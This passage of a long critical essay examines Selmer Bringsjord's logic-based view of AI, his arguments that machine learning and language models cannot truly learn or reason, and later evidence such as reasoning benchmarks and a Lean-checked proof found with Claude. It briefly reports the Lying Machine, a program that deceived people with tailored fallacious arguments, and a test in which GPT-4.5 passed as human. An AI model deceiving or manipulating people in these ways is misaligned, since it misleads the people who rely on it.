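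3. AI⁺ will create AI⁺⁺, a superintelligence.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but decline to judge whether the premises are true. They complain that neither Good nor Chalmers gives a rigorous account of how one class of machines could create a more powerful class. They add that a machine at one level of computing power "cannot possibly create another machine at a higher level". For example, they write that a linear-bounded automaton, which is a Turing machine with a tape no longer than a fixed multiple of its input, cannot create a full Turing machine.

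If "create" means "simulate", they are right, because some computations need more tape than the automaton has. But a finite table of instructions specifies a Turing machine completely, and a very weak program can print that table. Anyone with the parts and enough tape could then build the machine. Good's argument also doesn't require a machine to create one from a higher class in this hierarchy. Every real computer has a finite memory, and one can be far more capable than another because it is faster or runs a better program. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played much better chess than the engineers who built it.

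Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue more convincingly against John Searle, who had tried to calm fears of a malicious superintelligence by arguing that malice requires consciousness and that machines have none. They reject this reassurance, even though Bringsjord has long defended Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that a program that shuffles symbols by rule understands nothing. Most AI engineers, they point out, are content to build machines that map percepts to actions, with some formal stand-in for desire. If such a machine can play chess and *Jeopardy!*, then "it can certainly play the game of war", and its victims will take no comfort from the fact that it feels nothing. This seems plainly correct, because the danger lies in what the machine does.

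### Knowing and reading

The entry's criticism of neural networks is much harsher on the subject of knowledge. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an agent built by rejecting everything distinctive of logicism can't be said to know that anything is the case, because it has no declarative proposition to know. By their own account, this objection mostly doesn't apply to probabilistic AI, whose methods they call symbolic. In their example of a murder inquiry, if the murder weapon belongs to Mr Barolo, a program assigns a probability of 0.7 to the proposition that he is guilty.

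The charge applies to neural networks if knowing a proposition requires storing it as something like a sentence. That requirement is open to dispute. Most people know that 5,000,003 is greater than 12, though few have ever had the thought. A logicist will answer that they derive it from other things they have stored, but that is a hypothesis about how people work, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "know".

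Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that machine learning, as the textbooks present it, cannot model learning by reading, although that is probably the main way adults learn. In the textbooks, machine learning means finding a function from a sample of its values. For example, given the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the outputs 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the machine should arrive at n². They consider reading central to intelligence because intelligence requires vast knowledge, which machines can acquire only by reading or by having people type it in. Veterans of the field had made a similar complaint in 2003, at an anniversary of the American defence office that had funded AI for forty years.

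Their example of the problem is GloVe, a program that uses a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, to assign each word a list of numbers. The differences between these lists capture some analogies. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". But GloVe's largest ready-made version gave "paris" and "Paris" quite dissimilar lists. A person who made that mistake could correct it just by being told, but GloVe needed lengthy retraining on much more text.

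The example shows a real weakness of the programs of the time. The general argument is weaker, because anyone who reads a text and answers questions about it is also computing a function, from text and question to answer. The function-based view therefore doesn't rule out reading, and the open question was whether anybody could fit such a function well. Bringsjord and his coauthors had qualified their claim with "at least for the foreseeable future", but large language models soon fit such functions well.

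They advise builders to combine logical, probabilistic and neural techniques, but this advice fits awkwardly with their view of knowledge. One of their examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which combined a statistical search through possible moves with two neural networks. If a robot gets its premises about what is in front of it from a neural network, its proofs start from the output of a component that, on their account, has no knowledge.

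### "Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?"

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu made their full case against machine learning with Shreya Banerjee and the psychologist John Hummel. In "Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?", the four argued that such machines do not learn. The paper appears in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, the Leeds conference proceedings that Müller (2018) edited after two rounds of peer review.

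They begin in the classroom. A student hears about the factorial function at school and tells a parent that evening that she has learned it. The parent asks whether she really has, and tests her. According to the trade magazine Information Age, the paper lists three things that an agent *a* must be able to do if it has really learned a function *f*:

1. *a* understands the formal definition of *f*.
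2. *a* can produce *f*(*x*) for every natural number *x*.
3. *a* can produce a proof that what it supplied under 2 is correct.

The four treat these conditions as necessary but don't claim they are sufficient. Because "understands" is a murky word, they replace it with performance on test questions about the definition. The restriction to natural numbers excludes little, since a computer's inputs and outputs can all be coded as numbers.

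The argument is a reductio combined with a proof by cases, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Whoever has really learned *f* meets the three conditions.
2. Suppose that some present-day machine has really learned *f* by machine learning.
3. The machine received a finite sample of inputs and outputs, and it now produces values that approximate those of *f*.
4. Whichever kind of machine learning it used (neural, Bayesian or another), this process gave it no formal definition of *f* and no proof that its values are correct.
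5. So it fails the first and third conditions, which contradicts the supposition.

Squaring shows what the conditions demand. The five pairs from 1 to 5 fit n², but they fit this function equally well:

n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5)

At n = 6 the first function gives 36 and the second gives 156. A student who has the definition "n times n" can show that 36 is right, but a network that outputs 36 has happened to generalise as its trainers wanted and cannot explain why 156 would be wrong.

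The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. The first is very demanding. Many people can square any number they are given but have never proved anything, and on a strict reading of the third condition, they never learned to square numbers. Step 4 is a claim about the methods of 2017. A researcher could train a network on pairs of theorems and proofs, and the function it fits would then be the one the third condition requires. The authors offer their proof as a general method against any *contemporary* form of machine learning, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests.

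### Learning from nothing

The logicists' alternative is learning *ex nihilo* ("from nothing"), which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu introduced in 2019. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2020) expanded the idea. The learner, which doesn't need a large dataset, takes up a question that interests it, looks for a proof or a strong argument that answers it, adds the answer to what it knows, and moves on to another question.

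In their main example, a man called Robert sits down to dinner in the mansion of a couple he has never met. A waiter in a white tuxedo fills his glass and says, "Your apertif, sir." The group's automated reasoner gets the scene as five formulas. Three are facts: Robert has a drink, the server points to the drink, and the server utters "aperitif". The other two are general:

- If someone points to an object and utters a phrase, that phrase is the object's name.
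- If a phrase is an object's name, the object is the thing named by that phrase.

From these the reasoner proves, in about a tenth of a millisecond, that Robert has the thing named "aperitif".

A second proof concerns what people believe about each other. It assumes it is common knowledge that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy and that Robert perceives his host displaying wealth. In about 0.9 seconds, the reasoner derives that Robert believes his host is wealthy, that the host believes Robert believes this, and that Robert believes the host believes it.

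These proofs are correct, and simple curve-fitting does not produce the nested beliefs in them. But a person wrote both general premises, which supply nearly everything the proofs need. The premise about wealth is also false. When they tell the story, the authors explicitly say that the hosts may not be wealthy. In the calculus, however, whatever is known is true, so the two premises imply that the host is rich. A couple who had rented the mansion for the evening would be a counterexample.

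The authors set a high bar for learning. They hold that to learn something is to come to know it, and that knowledge is justified true belief. They anticipate the question of why the reasoner's conclusions should be *true*, and answer that the system is modelling other agents, so "truth is what the system knows". The truth of Robert's belief therefore depends on premises that nobody has checked against the world.

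Edmund Gettier's counterexamples also challenge this account of knowledge. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply that Smith does know, but only weakly. They put the strength at level 1 in one place and level 2 in another. The reply seems to miss the point, because Smith's belief would be true only by luck however strong his evidence about the Ford was.

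Logicists already had a method for learning from examples, called inductive logic programming. It looks for a hypothesis that is consistent with the background knowledge and, together with it, entails the observations. The authors find this too narrow. Someone who sees a man in a FedEx cap approaching with a small box learns that a delivery is coming, although he can't prove it, since the man might be wearing a Halloween costume. This criticism is fair, but another of their examples is mistaken. A pupil notices that 8 = 5 + 3 and 10 = 7 + 3, and guesses that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. First-order arithmetic expresses this guess in one line: for every n greater than 1, there are primes p and q such that p + q = 2n. The authors think it would take "some miracle" to express it in first-order logic or anything weaker.

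Bringsjord and his co-authors answer the objection that this is just reasoning by saying that any process that gives an agent genuine knowledge deserves to be called learning. This is reasonable, but they are much stricter about the word when their opponents use it.

### What the two sides disagree about

Bringsjord and his co-authors accuse machine-learning researchers of violating "ordinary language and ordinary meaning", but ordinary usage does not support them. People say that dogs learn to sit and toddlers learn to walk, though neither can supply a definition or a proof. The researchers have also been open about how they use the word. As Brooks recounts, the phrase "machine learning" dates from a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel on a program that played checkers, and Samuel's opening sentence describes the work in terms of how the computer behaves. Psychologists, too, count conditioning as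 learning. The Leeds paper surveys the kinds of learning that psychologists recognise and finds that only Jean Piaget's account of how children come to reason formally fits its conditions. Its authors count this against the other kinds, but the conditions could just as well be at fault.

The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn took a similar position in 1987, arguing that conditioning is not a form of learning, on the assumption that learning involves gaining knowledge through experience. In 2020, however, Bringsjord and colleagues granted that statistical machine learning can be seen as producing knowing-how, as opposed to knowing that something is the case. If both sides accept that a network can classify digits but can't prove that its answers are right, they agree about what the machine can do, and this part of the dispute is only about whether to call it learning.

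Whether anyone is entitled to trust the machine's next answer is a more substantial question, and here machine learning has theorems of its own. They concern learning that is "probably approximately correct". Suppose the true function is one of a finite set H of candidates, and the learner picks any candidate that fits m examples drawn independently at random. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the candidates shows that the learner's choice has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

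m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With a million candidates, 2,073 examples are enough to be 99.9% sure of an error rate of at most 1%.

This is a proof about learning from examples, of a type the entry mentions, but it doesn't satisfy the third condition. The theorist produces it, not the machine, and it bounds how often the machine will be wrong without showing that any particular answer is right. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, so a learner trained on the squares of numbers up to 100 gets no guarantee at 10,000. In the entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu point to the related problem of "adversarial" images, which someone has altered slightly so that they look normal to people but a network misreads them.

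*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) tries to bring the two sides closer. It starts from Gödel's theorem that a machine computes f(a) = b exactly when a matching formula is derivable in formal arithmetic. It then counts a machine as successful when each value has a derivation in a system that also contains the record of the data. This gives learned values something like the proofs that Bringsjord demands. But a derivation that a network outputs 36 for the input 6 is not yet a proof that 36 is the square of 6, because that proof needs a definition of squaring, which five data points don't contain.

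The other substantial disagreement is about where a capable machine's knowledge will come from. In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that during seventy years of AI, researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made quick progress, and then lost to general methods that made better use of ever cheaper computing power. Massive search prevailed in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play prevailed in Go. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods displaced hand-built accounts of words and edges. On this view, researchers should not put their effort into axioms like those about pointing and wealth in Robert's dinner party, however good the logic.

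Sutton extrapolates from history, and his best cases are tasks where a program can easily find out whether it did well. His argument does not provide the assurance Bringsjord wants for a hospital robot, whose overseers need to know in advance that it will not do something terrible. It also does not rule out theorem proving, since Sutton recommends both learning and search as general methods, and a theorem prover is a search program. Bringsjord and his colleagues had offered learning *ex nihilo* partly as an invitation to combine automated reasoners with statistical learning. If Sutton is right, such a combination could still include a prover, but most of the prover's premises would have to come from a source other than logicians writing them by hand.

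## Large language models and computer-checked proofs, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In an interview published that December (Mind Matters, 2022), Bringsjord divided the field into "shallow AI" and "real AI". Shallow AI, where he put machine learning, includes any function from inputs to outputs with "a smidgen of intelligence", even an insect's. Real AI is human-level or better, and its builders try to match, or perhaps exceed, what people do with their intellectual skills. This definition concerns performance, so a language model could in principle meet it.

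### "GPT-4 Can't Reason (Validly)"

In October 2023, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023), in *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs*, made a case against language models to IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. (The third author is Alexander Bringsjord.) One slide has the title "GPT-4 Can't Reason (Validly)", and the main argument is short:

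1. Today's large language models can't reason validly.
2. Intelligence analysis requires valid reasoning.
3. So today's models can't be good analysts, and they are dangerous assistants to human ones.

The claim about danger also assumes that analysts will believe a bad argument when a machine supplies it. The group has some evidence for this. Micah Clark's Lying Machine (2010) was a program that modelled how its audience reasons and built arguments to suit. Bringsjord and colleagues reported in 2024 that people found its fallacious arguments persuasive even when they also saw valid rebuttals. But the Lying Machine was a logic-based system, so formal reasoning does not prevent a machine from deceiving people.

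For the first premise, the slides cite "thousands" of failures, which the three call "totally predictable" from established theorems. They illustrate the problem with a sentence full of invented words, in which a best friend's "floozerbak" makes a "bejeeker" that is better than anyone else's. A language model first turns the sentence into a list of whole numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. A logician would instead write a formula, in which "best friend" becomes something like:

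∃x(Friend(x, me) ∧ ∀y((Friend(y, me) ∧ y ≠ x) → BetterFriend(x, y)))

Unlike the list of numbers, the formula shows that only one person can be the best friend. But digital computers store all text as numbers, including the formulas that ShadowProver works on. The example doesn't address what the machine computes from those numbers, which is what matters.

Their proposed remedy is more convincing. While an analyst works with a language model, logic software should check the model's reasoning and correct or reject it. They demonstrate this with HyperSlate, their patented program for building proofs partly by hand and partly by automated reasoning. In the example, the analyst has to work out from traffic through two ports, in different months, whether a two-part machine is in a region where it is not supposed to be. The 2024 paper recommends much the same for Galactica, a language model that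 wrote scientific papers and invented some of their references. Every output should come with an argument that people can inspect and a program can check.

Bringsjord's criticism of large language models had not softened by June 2025. *Variegated Common Sense Versus the Science of Universal Intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2025) presents a story in which aliens land in New York, hand over a cure for cancer, and give the United Nations one hour to grant them access to every computer on Earth. Advisers from three schools of thought counsel the Secretary-General. Bringsjord concludes that advice based on a statistical theory of intelligence would be "well nigh useless", and he extends this verdict to all advice from "foundation models", the class that includes large language models. He wrote the story, plays the winning adviser, and allows each side to use only its own theory. The story illustrates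 what he values in reasoning but does not test any model.

### Arkoudas's 21 problems

Konstantine Arkoudas, who had introduced the cognitive calculi with Bringsjord, tested GPT-4 on 21 simple problems, mostly deductive, in *GPT-4 Can’t Reason* (2023). He made up most of them and altered the rest so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. One of the altered problems was Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other".

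Arkoudas read GPT-4's explanations and proof attempts and pointed out errors to see how it responded, rather than computing a score. He distrusted the usual benchmarks because a model may have seen the questions in training and multiple-choice tests give credit for right answers reached for wrong reasons. GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems, and he judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning". He anticipated the objection that people also make mistakes, and argued that GPT-4's errors showed no grasp of basic ideas such as logical entailment, whereas a careless person corrects a slip when someone points it out.

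He reached the same verdict as Bringsjord but was much more careful about what it implied. He thought the best general argument against reasoning by language models was that no algorithm can solve every reasoning problem, a result from the theory of computation. But this result applies equally to theorem provers and people, and real problems often have a structure that clever methods can exploit. He thought it implausible that a language model would come to reason as well as a trained engineer, but he would not rule it out in advance and said that each system had to be tested separately. His finding therefore applies only to GPT-4 as it was in 2023. The claim in the IARPA slides is also limited to the models "of today", although the appeal to theorems suggests a more permanent limitation.

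### What later models could do

In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) compared three leading models from December 2023 with three from August 2024. They used PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false questions, so no model could have memorised the answers. For example, a question might state that every cat is a reptile, every reptile is a plant and Tom is a cat, then ask whether Tom is a plant. The premises are often false, so a model cannot rely on general knowledge, and PrOntoQA also mixes in irrelevant statements.

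Each model answered about 100 questions at each of three lengths (one, two or three steps of deduction) under each of six sets of instructions. Three of the sets gave it strategies from automated theorem proving: reasoning forward from the facts, reasoning backward from the question, or working backward to find the relevant facts and rules, then reasoning forward from them. Guessing would get about 50% right.

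| Model | No instructions | Forward from the facts | Backward from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 47% | 69% | 56% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | 48% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 83% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73% | 98% | 93% |

McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that progress had stalled after GPT-4. Without instructions, the 2024 models improved on GPT-4 almost entirely because they wrote out their steps, while GPT-4 usually answered with a single word. But GPT-4 had already scored 99% with the right instructions, so a better model could have scored only slightly higher on the test.

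The table also shows that Arkoudas went too far in calling the model "utterly" incapable of reasoning. When told how, it could follow a chain of up to three deductions almost without error. These chains are much simpler than many of his problems, so the table is compatible with his results.

By June 2025 the stall had ended, and models trained to think at length before answering did significantly better on PrOntoQA than those of 2024. Another method, which used less computation, worked nearly perfectly. A language model with fewer than 15 billion parameters, small by current standards, translated each question into a standard form, and Z3, a conventional logic solver, did the deduction. This is close to the hybrid Bringsjord recommends, in which a neural network interprets the English and a logic system draws the inferences.

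Some claims in the 2018 encyclopedia entry have held up less well. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote there that the most articulate computers "still can't meaningfully debate a sharp toddler". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to act like a human. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A toddler could not hold such a conversation, though a five-minute chat is not a deep debate.

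The entry also pointed to questions that IBM's *Jeopardy!* program Watson could not answer because no stored text contains the answer. For example, someone has 4 foos and 5 bars, then gets 3 bazes that are also foos. How many foos do they have now? Current models easily find the answer, 7. They can also read an unfamiliar document and answer questions that depend on combining its parts, which weakens the entry's criticism about learning by reading. Unlike a person who learns from a book, though, they don't usually retain what they read after the conversation ends unless other software stores it for them.

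Song, Han and Goodman (2026) found in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that large language models still have significant reasoning failures, even in seemingly simple situations. Bringsjord was right that people should not trust a model's reasoning just because it reads well.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Bernhard Riemann had stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

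ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes computer checks that confirmed both results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The same checks confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

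Claude and Lean did very different jobs. Alpöge and Claude shared the work of finding the proof, which meant choosing a series of steps that leads to the goal from an enormous number of possible steps, including deciding which intermediate results to aim for. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

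Lean then checks the result mechanically. In its logic, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in reverse order. A small program called the kernel works out the type of each expression and compares it with the statement. If a step is wrong, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. Lean also has tools that fill in routine algebra, but they could not have planned a proof like this one.

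The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust Claude. People still have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no dubious axioms. This is much easier than reading the proof, because Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the hypothesis in a few lines.

The proof refutes the claim that learned systems can't produce valid proofs. Lean only checks whether a proof is valid, so a defender of the claim can't argue that Claude merely proposed a proof and Lean made it valid. A model with no grasp of what follows from what would not have worked through millions of lines. A better reply is that Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so the case doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Even so, a trained network contributed a large part of a valid proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. This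 also undermines the Leeds argument against machine learning, which assumed that learning gives a machine no proofs of its answers.

A weaker version of Bringsjord's premise still holds. An answer from a language model, like one from a mathematician, is not guaranteed to be valid until someone checks it.

People also disagree about whether "reasoning" is the right word for what happens inside the model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still put the word in quotation marks, two months after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in one attempt. Arkoudas had wanted models to get the right answer for the right reasons. A Lean proof states all the reasons that matter for its conclusion, but the network may have found them in a quite different way.

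This gives fairly good support to Bringsjord's claim that formal proof is indispensable. Nobody could have refereed 17 million lines by hand, and Lean's community could not have certified them within a day without a formal logic. Mathematicians accepted many earlier theorems without formal proofs, so formal proof isn't indispensable to all mathematics, but it is much harder to do without when machines write arguments faster than people can read them.

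But logic had a narrower role here than Bringsjord had given it. In the hyper-logicism of 1991, every proposition a machine thinks about is a formula in its symbol system. Claude is a neural network that learned to write formulas, and the theorem-proving program did not have to search for the proof. The result also depended on combining the two traditions that he wanted to separate in his 2008 manifesto. It looks most like the remedy he proposed to IARPA, in which a language model supplies the reasoning and logic software accepts or rejects it.

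That remedy will be harder to apply in an intelligence agency. The meaning of "zeta function" is settled, but an analyst's premises about ports and shipments may be false, and a proof checker can't detect false premises. Having two parts in the same region also isn't the same as having a working machine, so someone has to decide what else the proof must show.

### A symbolic program on ARC-AGI-2

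A purely symbolic program can still make some progress on problems designed to be hard for neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which contains no neural network, and test it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule. Most people can solve most of them, usually in a few minutes.

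AlexNot searches for short programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It keeps a population of candidate programs, varies them, and favours those that describe the examples most compactly. It also uses built-in detectors for basic ideas such as movement and counting. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the best neural entry in the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's own puzzles, higher than either system alone.

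These results are good for so little computing, but they are far below those of the leading models. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a large neural model not subject to the contest's tight hardware limits, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

AlexNot also only partly supports logicism. A person can read every rule it finds, which Bringsjord would welcome. But it finds them by fitting programs to examples rather than proving them from premises, so different rules can fit the same grids, just as two functions fit the squares from 1 to 25. Case and Danger say that the field should not return to purely symbolic AI.

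### Why Bringsjord thinks minds will stay ahead

Bringsjord has spent his career building reasoning machines, yet he believes that none will ever equal the human mind. According to a speaker biography, Global Outlook's *Selmer Bringsfjord*, he engineers "ever-smarter computing machines" for his sponsors, while his "armchair" reasoning has convinced him that minds will always be superior. The two are consistent, because a machine can keep improving without ever passing a fixed limit. His belief that minds are superior fits badly with the first thesis of hyper-logicism, that persons are Turing machines, though he assumed that thesis without proving it.

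On his web page, Bringsjord recommends "The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds", a paper he wrote with Arkoudas in 2004, as preparation for his side of the debate. To hypercompute is to compute something that no Turing machine can. The standard example is the halting problem: given any program, say whether it will eventually stop. Without its formal details, the argument goes roughly like this:

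1. If a mind is a Turing machine, it is one necessarily.
2. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem for every program.
3. A human mind could possibly solve it.
4. So human minds are not Turing machines.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which requires only that a mind could do this, not that anyone ever has. But if minds are Turing machines, the premise is false, so someone who thinks they are has no reason to grant it. Being able to imagine such a mind does not show that one is possible. David Hilbert, for example, hoped for a procedure that would settle every question in first-order logic, and it turned out to be impossible.

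The Riemann proof is relevant here because mathematicians know how to write a program that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. The proof shows that this program runs forever, which settles one famous case of the halting problem. One case can't refute a premise about all cases, but this one makes it harder to cite people's success on difficult individual cases as evidence that minds have a power machines lack.

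Bringsjord has also defended an argument from the philosopher James Ross, which he discussed in an interview with Mind Matters (2024). Ross argued that a person who adds is definitely adding rather than computing some other function, whereas a physical device never is, because everything it ever does also fits another function that gives different answers for numbers it never reaches. He concluded that formal thinking is not physical. A critic can reply that a person's sums are finite too, and that our confidence in what we mean may come from the same kind of physical process. Even if Ross is right, his argument is about what thoughts are and does not limit which theorems a machine can print.

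Rapaport takes the opposing side in their planned debate book. He defines AI as the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable. Turing's proof about the halting problem persuaded everyone who understood it, but no argument about the mind has done the same. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI should fail, a weaker claim than predicting that it will succeed.

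Rapaport asks for this kind of argument, so he and Bringsjord agree on what would settle the matter but disagree about whether the modal argument works. General acceptance is an imperfect test, since a sound proof can take years to convince people. But the third premise gives Rapaport a good reason to withhold his agreement.

In an essay on language models and the Turing test, Rapaport (2026) allows that the models may not be intelligent, but he agrees with Turing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. Bringsjord disagrees about what matters. According to the summary of his Mind Matters interview, *Why Logic and Cognition Set Us Apart from Machines*, machines only manipulate symbols and lack true understanding, however human they appear.

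The debate has not yet appeared in print, and in 2026 Bringsjord's page still listed the book as forthcoming. Rapaport's draft dates from June 2022, and the plan was for each side to add a rejoinder.
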